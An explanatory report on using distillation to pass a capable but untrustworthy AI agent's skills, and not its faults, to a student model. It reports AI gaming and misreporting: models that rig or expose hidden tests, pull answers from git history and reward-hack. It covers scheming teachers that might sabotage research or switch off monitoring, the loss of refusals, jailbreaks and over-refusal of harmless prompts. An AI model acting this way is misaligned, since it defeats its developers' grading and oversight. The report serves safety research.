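# Distilling safe behaviour from capable but unsafe AI agents, and how far it works as capability grows

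## Teachers, students and constraints

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. For most of its history, developers have used it to turn large models into cheaper ones. AI safety researchers also hope to use it when the teacher is a highly capable agent that its developer cannot trust, so that the student learns the teacher's skill without its faults.

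OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would be a natural teacher for such an attempt, because it can clearly do long and difficult software work but also cheats, and a developer would like the work without the cheating. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

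A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. It generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions on one task.

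Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding, the grader is usually a hidden test suite, because tests need no human judge. But an attempt that rigs the tests earns the same score as one that repairs the program, so training strengthens both. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing what the developer intended.

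Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for this habit in current coding models. Gui gave them 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network access and with every later version of the code deleted from the project history. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, typically by searching the history for the official fix, then git's raw storage, then the rest of the disk. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. Gui did not train the models, so this is an inference from their behaviour, but it fits the way the reward works.

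Giving a model a good character before reinforcement learning did not prevent reward hacking in the experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). The paper trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and two character-trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allow cheating. It then measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheat can pass.

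One worry about a teacher like this is that it habitually cheats, and a larger one is that it pursues a goal. A goal-directed agent chooses its actions, over many steps, by whether they bring about some outcome. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) suggest testing for this by changing what a system's actions lead to, letting the system find out, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A firm passes this test if it resets its price when its customers become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it does nothing when the pipe gets wider. If a model is pursuing test scores in this sense, it will look for another way to cheat when one is closed. Gui's traces look like this, although a well-rehearsed sequence of commands would leave much the same traces.

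### Three ways to imitate

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, but the idea is older. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis, counts the model compression of Bucilă and colleagues (2006) among distillation's forerunners. Hinton and colleagues had noticed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers are informative. A network shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". So they trained small networks to match all of a large network's probabilities. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large one. The aim was compression, so the copy was meant to be as close as possible to the original. The later use in safety, which Eric Drexler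 took up in a 2015 report and Ryan Greenblatt in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, calls for a copy whose inclinations differ from the original's.

Developers now distil language models in three main ways. The context $c$ is the prompt and everything that has followed it so far. The teacher gives the next token $a$ probability $q(a \mid c)$, and the student gives it probability $p(a \mid c)$. Training reduces a number called the loss.

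The simplest method has the teacher write texts $y$ and trains the student to predict them token by token. The loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid c_t).$$

Training a student on a teacher's text requires no other access to the teacher, and it treats every token alike, including any reasoning in the text. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a model that planned to "fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true". A student trained on such a passage learns to predict the plan along with the code.

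If the developer can read off the teacher's probabilities, the student can match the whole distribution at each position instead of a single drawn token:

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)}.$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the student is from the teacher. It is zero only when the two agree exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that cross-entropy against the teacher's full probabilities equals this divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which is constant. Text sampled from the teacher therefore trains the student towards the same target, but with more noise.

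Both methods are off-policy, which is to say that the student learns from text it did not write. Once it is working alone it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included, and the teacher's text may offer no guidance there. In on-policy distillation the student writes the attempts and the teacher scores them token by token:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t \sum_a p(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c_t)}{q(a \mid c_t)}.$$

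The student determines where it gets supervision and the teacher supplies the target probabilities, according to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested training on the student's own attempts with T5, a family of small Google models of that time. The gain on arithmetic problems was 1.9 times that of the usual methods. The approach has since become common enough to warrant a survey.

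The divergence in the last formula runs in the opposite direction and is called reverse KL. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that forward KL penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Comparing the entire vocabulary at every position takes a lot of compute, so *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes comparing only the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Any other token is left out, even if it has a high probability under the teacher.

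### What the loss leaves open

In this example, an agent faces a failing test and can either repair the code, ask the user or edit the test. The probabilities below are invented, and each action is treated as a single step, though it would really take many tokens.

| Situation and model | Repair the code | Ask the user | Edit the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug, teacher | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
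| Ordinary bug, student before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary bug, student after training | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Contradictory test, teacher | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Contradictory test, student A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Contradictory test, student B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Start with the ordinary bug. Before training, the forward KL is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.60} + 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.30} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} \approx 0.227 \text{ nats},$$

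and the reverse KL is about 0.314. After training they are roughly 0.0006 and 0.0007. The expected cross-entropy falls from 0.602 to 0.376 and can never go below 0.375, the teacher's entropy, so a developer who watches cross-entropy should not wait for it to reach zero. By any of these measures the student is an excellent copy.

Suppose a test contradicts the specification, so no honest repair can pass it, and the training data contain no such case. The teacher edits the test nine times in ten. Students A and B both behave exactly like the trained student on ordinary bugs, so they have the same training loss, 0.0006 nats. On the contradictory test, A copies the teacher's cheating and B asks the user. The forward KL on that test would be 0 for A and about 2.43 nats for B, but the training loss does not include it, because the loss averages only over situations in the training data. The developer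 therefore cannot tell from the training record whether training produced A or B.

On-policy distillation does not close this gap and can make matters worse. The student's own attempts reach contexts that the teacher's text never did, but they still start from prompts the developer chose. If an attempt runs into a contradictory test, the teacher scores it there too, and the reverse KL penalises student B by about 2.33 nats for asking the user when the teacher would have cheated.

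The choice of divergence also does not separate good habits from bad ones. Suppose that on some hard task in the data the teacher repairs the code with probability 0.60, asks with probability 0.01 and edits the test with probability 0.39. A student that repairs the code with probability 0.98 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.01 has a loss of 1.13 nats under forward KL and 0.44 under reverse KL. Reverse KL penalises the student less for dropping the habit of editing the test, but both losses reach zero only when the student edits the test as often as the teacher does.

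A student can still learn from its teacher how to handle situations omitted from the training data. Hinton and colleagues tested this by removing every 3 from the data on which a small network learned to match a large one. The small network made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors arose because a single setting, which controlled the network's overall tendency to answer "3", was far too low. When the experimenters raised it, the small network got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction using test results, which somewhat inflates the figure. Even so, the large network's probabilities on other digits had evidently contained a good deal of information about what a 3 looks like. This is useful for compression, but less welcome to a developer who leaves the teacher's cheating out of the data, because the student may still learn to cheat as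 the teacher does.

### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit the student must respect, and whether distillation preserves it depends a lot on the kind of limit.

The most familiar kind of constraint is a refusal, such as when someone asks the agent to write malware and it declines. Refusals are comparatively easy to handle because the developer can include such requests in the training data and test the student by making them.

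A default under ambiguity is what an agent does when its instructions don't settle what to do. For example, if a test contradicts the specification and nobody has told the agent which takes priority, a safe default is to report the conflict and leave the test unchanged. Such ambiguity is rare in ordinary work, so data collected from that work contain few examples of the default.

Other constraints are hard prohibitions on actions that the agent must not take, whatever the instructions or the payoff. One might be switching off the monitoring system, which an agent can decide to do unprompted as a means to finish the job. Average performance is a poor measure of compliance here, because even one breach in a million steps violates the prohibition. Demonstrations are also of limited use, because the student sees only the trajectory, and an agent that holds back from switching off the monitor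 can produce the same trajectory as one that never thought of it.

The last kind is a missing ability. For example, an agent may be unable to build a working exploit, however it is prompted, because it never learned how. One bad answer does not establish this, because a student that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. The tester has to try hard to elicit the ability, with better prompts and perhaps further training.

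### Ability and propensity

Refusals, defaults and prohibitions concern a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when free to choose, whereas a missing ability concerns what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that could assign staff to tasks in the best way but allocates them poorly because of a bias about age or gender. In the paper's experiments, measures of ability and propensity together predicted a model's behaviour better than either did alone. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, providers should now look at a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

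The distinction can even take the form of a number. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's abilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the agent would score if it made full use of the abilities it shows on separate subtasks. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 fell short of 1. Typically a model could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task, and did it much worse as one step in building a tower. Agents have improved enormously since, but the measure still makes sense: two agents with equal abilities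 can have quite different scores. Propensities also shift with circumstances in a way that makes them awkward to pin down. METR believes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

Developers who use safety distillation hope that abilities and propensities pass from teacher to student at different rates. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, expect those rates to depend on the training data, the choice of student and the training settings, all of which the developer controls. The hope is reasonable because, although debugging takes many demonstrations to teach, a developer with a capable teacher can generate them in bulk on tasks where the teacher behaves well. But distillation losses compare token probabilities and do not distinguish tokens that express a skill from tokens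 that express an unsafe propensity. Leaving unsafe behaviour out of the demonstrations may not be enough, because a trait can also pass through data that does not show it, which is called subliminal transfer. The developer therefore has to choose the data, student and training settings so that the student learns debugging faster than it learns to cheat.

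## Which safeguards survive ordinary distillation

Most developers distil a model to get a cheaper copy or a better reasoner, and they choose the training data accordingly. Suppose a developer has the teacher solve 100,000 mathematics problems and trains a student on the solutions. The teacher may reliably refuse to write malware, but the data contains no requests for malware, so the student is not trained on any refusals. Its response to such a request depends on its starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins) and on any side effects of training on mathematics.

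Ordinary distillation probably makes the student refuse less often. Every solution in the data complies with its prompt, so training reinforces only compliance. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when nobody intends it. Refusals can also be fragile to begin with. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a student that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. On some prompts, the first sentence of the student's reasoning determined whether it refused, and openings with similar meanings consistently led to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, refusal developed more gradually during the reasoning.

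### Students of DeepSeek-R1

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four students of DeepSeek-R1, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Instruction tuning teaches a raw language model to follow requests and usually to decline some of them. The smallest student was better at mathematics than its instruction-tuned counterpart, solving 82.8% of a set of problems compared with 49.8%.

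To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 1,200 openings that invite an offensive continuation, and an automated scorer rated the results from 0 to 100. The system prompt either was neutral, forbade toxic language or demanded it. For stereotyping, they asked the models to agree or disagree with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and another model judged the answers. For privacy, they put five people's personal details in the prompt and asked for one of those details, sometimes after three examples in which the assistant disclosed such details or refused to. They also asked questions about news from after the models' training, which a careful model should often decline to answer.

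The averages below cover the four students and their four counterparts. The paper's baseline averages also include models with no distilled counterpart, which makes toxicity look slightly worse after distillation than it was.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity score, prompt forbids toxicity | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity score, prompt demands toxicity | 37.7 | 45.1 |
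| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Personal details leaked after examples of refusal | 27.9% | 5.1% |
| Personal details leaked after examples of disclosure | 96.6% | 49.7% |
| Declines questions about later news | 26.7% | 8.2% |

Under a neutral prompt, the students were on average about as toxic as their counterparts, but individual pairs differed widely in both directions. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 15.7 and its counterpart 32.6, while the Llama student scored 19.7 and its counterpart 8.1. The four counterparts ranged from 8 to 33, and the four students only from 16 to 23. The students plausibly picked up a common level of toxicity from their shared teacher, in which case no safeguard really survived. When the prompt demanded toxic language, the Llama student scored 50.1 and its counterpart 8.1, so in that family a strong safeguard was missing after distillation.

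The rise in stereotyping comes almost entirely from the smallest student, which gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time, compared with 16% for its counterpart. The other three students stayed at 2% or below.

Only privacy clearly improved, and part of that improvement may not reflect a safeguard. After examples of disclosure, the students leaked the detail in about 50% of replies but explicitly refused in only 15%. In the remaining 35% or so, they did neither, and some of those replies may be failed attempts to answer.

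DeepSeek started all four students from base models that had not yet had instruction tuning. Each student and its counterpart were therefore trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them does not show what the student lost in training. The simpler explanation for missing safeguards is that the students started without much safety training and DeepSeek's distillation data did not supply enough of it.

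A second group of models in the same study, called s1.1, gives better evidence that training can weaken limits a student already has. These models started out instruction-tuned and were then trained on about a thousand worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Kini and colleagues class them as fine-tuned, but they too learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Under a prompt forbidding toxic language, their average toxicity score rose from 18.7 to 40.9. After examples of refusal, their leak rate rose from 31.6% to 82.7%. Some of this may be general damage, since the smallest s1.1 model also got worse at mathematics and refused all the short, harmless moral questions.

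Kini and colleagues suggest using the KL divergence between a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned baseline as a warning sign, but it could miss many important changes. For the smallest R1 student, the divergence was about 357 on neutral toxicity prompts and 12 on the news questions, yet the student declined 13.5% of questions about later news, against 29.1% for its counterpart. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so it can stay low even when a short answer changes in an important way.

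### Refusals

The loss was much larger on harmful requests. Kini and colleagues report that adversarial prompts about matters such as violence and fraud failed 80% of the time against instruction-tuned models and 20% of the time against distilled ones. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports results for DeepSeek's distilled students on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The 14-billion-parameter student fully refused 24.5% of the unsafe prompts, and the 32-billion-parameter student fully refused 26.5%. A reply can be safe without being a full refusal, so these refusal rates somewhat overstate the danger.

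The students also refused harmless prompts. In Kini and colleagues' tests, they declined to judge 32% of short, harmless moral questions, while their counterparts declined fewer than 1%. The smallest student fully refused 18.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students. Yet it also gave the least harmless replies of any distilled model in the Chinese-language tests of *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

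Some of this weakness was already present in the teacher. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions. That test differs from XSTest, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the loss from distillation. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that more than 20% of the model's responses were unsafe when it ran alone, and around 10% when a separate risk-control system checked them. A student that imitates only the model does not acquire that system, so its developer has to build another one.

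Developers can restore refusals after distillation with more safety training. The *RealSafe-R1* versions of the two larger students, which had this training, fully refused 87.0% and 81.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and kept strong general abilities. The original students' low refusal rates therefore reflect what DeepSeek trained them on, rather than an inability of reasoning models of that size to refuse.

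### Why a teacher's errors transfer

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, found that students copied a teacher's mistakes more readily than its good behaviour, which makes an imperfect teacher a bigger problem. They trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models to measure functional transfer, meaning how much more often a student behaves like its teacher than it would have without the teacher's influence.

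Two models trained on the same data will agree on many answers anyway, so the measure needs controls. One control is a model trained independently, with the same data in a different order. The other goes through the same distillation procedure, except that the "teacher" gives every possible answer equal probability and so carries no information. The researchers say that transfer has occurred only if the student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do, on most of their measures of similarity. They then split the extra agreement in two:

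$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control}).$$

Here $A_{\text{right}}$ is how often a model gives the teacher's answer on questions the teacher gets right, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same rate on questions the teacher gets wrong. If $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, the teacher's errors have transferred disproportionately.

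In many image experiments there was little transfer, and the control with the uninformative teacher often had the best accuracy. Where transfer was substantial, the student's agreement with the teacher rose more on the teacher's incorrect predictions than on its correct ones. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by about 2 percentage points on correct predictions and by up to 10 points on incorrect ones. Larger students had the same problem. Between the narrowest student and one as wide as the teacher, the gain in correct agreement grew about 2.4 times and the gain in incorrect agreement more than 5 times.

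The training loss partly explains this. The students learned from a mixture of the true answers, with weight $1-\alpha$, and the teacher's probabilities, with weight $\alpha$. For a wrong answer $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for that answer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \alpha q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the student's probability and $q_k$ the teacher's. The gradient is zero when $p_k = \alpha q_k$. If the teacher gives a wrong answer probability 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, training pulls the student towards 0.45, whereas the true label alone would pull it towards 0.

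But I would expect some asymmetry even if the student had no special tendency to copy errors, because agreement on errors has more room to rise.

Suppose a control model matches the teacher's answer on 90% of the questions the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. A student that halves the remaining disagreement on both sets will match the teacher more often than the control does, by 5 percentage points on the first set and 30 on the second. The finding still matters for safety, because an independently trained model would lack the teacher's distinctive mistakes.

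A student can also copy a specific fault from its teacher. The researchers trained a teacher on text in which they had replaced "the" with "tha". On clean test text, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and an independently trained control wrote it 106 times. Students wrote it 436 times on average when the teacher's probabilities had a weight of 0.9, even though the rest of their training signal came from the original text. In a related experiment, flattening the teacher's probabilities reduced error transfer but nearly eliminated the gain in correct agreement. The largest gain in incorrect agreement fell from 6.32 to 2.20 points, and the largest gain in correct agreement fell from 1.85 to 0.11.

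These models are tiny, and choosing a wrong letter is very different from taking an unsafe action. The closest result for refusals comes from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), which used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, yet the students became less safe after training on its refusals. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small flaws, and that it may also have made the students forget their earlier safety training.

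### Copies made without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argued that models distilled without permission are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that US companies build against uses such as developing bioweapons. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise claims, without giving measurements, that copies keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any, of the safety training".

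Ordinary distillation could plausibly fail to pass on a teacher's refusals because the student sees few of them. The brief lists mathematics, coding, image processing and general reasoning as the usual targets, and prompts on these subjects will rarely produce a refusal. It also matters whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), teachers were given a hidden rule to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, and they followed it almost perfectly. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of the rule, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more. Companies that copy a model through its public interface generally get only text. Broad habits can transfer more readily than the hidden rule did. In the same experiments, students picked up behaviour associated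 with particular benchmarks even from sequences of numbers.

However, none of these measurements involves a model distilled without permission. DeepSeek's students had a teacher from the same company, and that teacher's safeguards were modest. A company that copies Claude's coding ability can also give the student safety training, as *RealSafe-R1* did for DeepSeek's students. Whether the copy is safe then depends heavily on what that company chooses to do.

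Critics of the laboratories mostly dispute the laboratories' description of the practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls "distillation attacks" a horrible term, because distillation is standard across the industry and the real offence is jailbreaking or abusing access to a model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, also rejects the word "theft", arguing that the copier never obtains the weights and that copyright, patent and trade secret law fit the practice poorly. Neither offers evidence that safeguards survive distillation. Sokhansanj treats the question as open and asks the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards".

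### Results by kind of constraint

There is less evidence about agents. *Imprinting* (2026) gave students a choice between an acceptable tool and a misaligned one, and pressured them to use the misaligned one. One student, distilled into Qwen2.5-7B, almost never did, which is encouraging but not enough for a hard prohibition. The teacher's conduct clearly matters. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), students complied with a policy when their teacher had followed it, but often broke it when their teacher had broken it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe habits can pass to students even through filtered agent trajectories.

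| Constraint | After ordinary distillation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Weakens | Safety score of 20%, against 80% for instruction-tuned models (Kini and colleagues) |
| Refusing only on a rare trigger | Mostly lost through text; survives better through probabilities | *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* |
| Avoiding toxic language | Survives on average; weakens when the prompt demands toxicity | Kini and colleagues |
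| Avoiding stereotypes | Weakens in the smallest student; changes little in the others under neutral prompts | Kini and colleagues |
| Withholding personal details | Improves | Kini and colleagues |
| Default of declining when the answer is unknown | Weakens | 8.2% of later-news questions declined, against 26.7% (Kini and colleagues) |
| Hard prohibition on an action | Untested as a guarantee | Only propensities measured (*Imprinting*) |
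| Missing dangerous ability | Untested | These studies measure behaviour, with no sustained attempt to elicit a missing ability |

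## Choosing the student's starting point

A student behaves like its starting checkpoint in situations the distillation data don't cover, as DeepSeek's students did with harmful requests. A developer with an unsafe teacher can therefore start from a model that neither cheats nor schemes and train it only on the teacher's good work.

Initial weights can matter even when two students end up behaving alike. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the oracle's token probabilities in both languages. The loss fell almost to zero for both, so both became about as good at English and as bad at Korean as the oracle. When each was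 then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The same happened with models that had once learned to multiply and divide.

The bilingual student had evidently kept much of its Korean in its weights, although this did not show in its outputs. Training an unsafe model to imitate a safe one may therefore hide a dangerous ability without removing it. A tendency such as cheating may not persist in the same way, but a developer cannot confirm that it is gone by checking the student's ordinary outputs.

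### Going back to before reinforcement learning

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 proposal, published by Redwood Research, starts from a student that the developer has good reason to trust. It has four steps.

1. The developer takes a powerful model that it suspects of serious misalignment. Greenblatt has in mind a model that could automate a substantial part of the work inside an AI company.
2. It chooses a weaker student that it is confident is not seriously misaligned. The typical choice is the teacher's own base model, saved after it had learned to predict ordinary text and before any reinforcement learning. The student can be as large as the teacher, and it can even start from random weights.
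3. It has the teacher produce trajectories on tasks where the teacher shows the skills the developer wants and behaves well, and it discards any bad trajectories it detects.
4. It trains the student to imitate the rest, aiming to recover nearly all of the teacher's ability.

The third step gives the developer more freedom than it had when training the teacher. During that training, it had to use the tasks the model learned most from, even if some of them rewarded cheating. It could not discard every attempt that cheated, because many of them also contained useful work. Reinforcement learning against a cheating detector would also have trained the model to evade the detector. In distillation, the developer does not optimise the teacher against the filter, so a less reliable filter may be good enough.

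The developer can also briefly train the teacher not to cheat on one set of tasks, then collect the demonstrations on those tasks. This might leave a scheming teacher as dangerous as before. But if the teacher began scheming because reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, a student trained on demonstrations without cheating may never start to scheme.

All of this depends on the base model being benign. Greenblatt thinks that is a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025, so it becomes weaker with each new generation. It would also become weaker if future models did much of their reasoning in internal states rather than text, because misalignment might then arise during initial training, before the checkpoint the developer wants to return to. A student trained only on text would then also have more hidden processing to reconstruct.

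### Why it should be cheap

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic problem. Training makes the whole attempt less likely but doesn't identify whether the mistake was in the order of operations or in the arithmetic. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, whereas a teacher that scores each token of a 10,000-token attempt supplies 10,000 comparisons. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), every laboratory that uses distillation in this way gives the same justification.

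On-policy distillation can take about a tenth of the compute of reinforcement learning. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a model reached 70% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The 1,800 hours are enough only if a good teacher already exists, as it does in Greenblatt's proposal. However, his students learn from the teacher's trajectories, not from their own attempts, and an agent's work over many hours may be harder to distil than competition mathematics.

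Reproducing what a model learned before reinforcement learning would take more compute. Greenblatt doubts that anyone can be sure of matching the base model of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of early 2025, with a fifth of its training compute. This is a strong practical reason to start from the teacher's base model, which already has that knowledge. The developer then has enough compute to distil repeatedly with different tasks and filters, provided it can tell which students are safer.

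### Three ways it could fail

Some bad trajectories may be too subtle for the filter. Suppose the developer wants a student that can do alignment research, and so includes the teacher's research in the data. A scheming teacher could sabotage that research in ways that neither an AI reviewer nor a human notices, or poison the data more indirectly, without any single action being bad. The student might copy the sabotage, or it might generalise from it and behave outrageously on rare occasions that look nothing like research.

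The procedure could also fail even if every trajectory is harmless. The exact pattern of the teacher's choices is evidence about the system that made them, so a student trained to fit that pattern closely may develop an internal structure and safety properties much like the teacher's.

The original cause of the misalignment may still be present when the student is trained. If training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, training the student will tend to produce one too, however clean the demonstrations. Greenblatt thinks this case might be "basically hopeless". Overall, he considers safety techniques based on distillation mildly to moderately promising, and thinks they could be surprisingly practical because they require few resources.

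The choice of student affects some of these failures more than others. A student unlike the teacher is probably less likely to reconstruct the teacher's internals. But choosing a dissimilar student gives little protection against sabotage in the text itself, since any capable student can learn from it. And if capability itself causes scheming, the student will end up scheming whatever its starting point.

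### Starting with almost no knowledge

An older scheme aims for a starting point with almost nothing except the ability to learn. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagines a time when AI systems can improve other AI systems, their inner workings are opaque, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest adequate description.

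Drexler's "distillation" does not mean imitating outputs. The developer instructs a capable system to build the smallest system that can still learn. In symbols, if $\ell(m)$ is the length of the shortest available description of a system $m$, the task is to find

$$m^{*} = \arg\min_{m}\ \ell(m)\quad\text{such that } m \text{ passes a set of tests after studying a curriculum.}$$

The system is tested after the curriculum, so it does not need to contain the subject matter beforehand. Minimising the system's description removes vocabulary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. Infants show that starting without a vocabulary is possible in principle, because they know no words at first and can learn any language. Minimising the description also removes history, biology and even facts such as the mass of the electron.

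The developer then copies the learner and teaches each copy a single specialty, such as proving theorems or designing hypersonic aircraft, from material the developer has audited. Drexler calls this control of inputs "knowledge metering". A further round of compression can remove the ability to learn and leave a fixed specialist. The developer can also restart the specialist from the same saved state before every task, so nothing it picks up on one task carries over to the next.

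For larger jobs, the developer combines specialists. In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one component discusses sketches and requirements with the user, and another turns them into a physical specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue. The component that talks to the user does no engineering, and the engineering components receive only the physical specification. The system can therefore build up a catalogue of useful designs without accumulating knowledge of the outside world.

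The scheme assumes that the system doing the distilling is not working against its developers. Drexler expects the ability to improve AI to arrive before dangerous agency, or at least expects developers could reach that ability again from an early, harmless checkpoint. Greenblatt's developer is in a worse position because it already has a powerful model it suspects is unsafe.

Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might hide its plans inside structures the learner needs. He replies that distillation could build new, compact structures to do the same job, so nobody would have to understand the old ones before discarding them. But if the suspect system builds the replacements, it can hide something in them too. Compactness also excludes detailed plans better than it excludes goals. A plan to take over a particular data centre requires many facts about that centre, whereas a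 general drive to gain resources might have a very short description.

Drexler also concedes that it can be hard to judge what a specialist could infer from the little it has learned, and that individually safe specialists could be dangerous in combination. He acknowledges, too, that reasoning from ends to means lies on a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

Today's language models learn their general abilities from enormous amounts of text, so developers have no compact, empty learner of this kind to start from. Greenblatt suggests a more modest version, in which a capable teacher writes training data that omit a chosen subject. This might produce a capable student that knows very little about AI. Removing the subject from the teacher's own training data might have weakened the teacher too much. The student could still infer some of the missing knowledge from how the teacher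 writes about other subjects.

### Removing an ability by damaging the copy

Lee and colleagues developed a way to leave out one ability without training a model from scratch. Ordinary unlearning trains a model to do badly on examples of the unwanted ability while keeping its performance on other examples. One common method pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the unwanted material. In the researchers' arithmetic model, this method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

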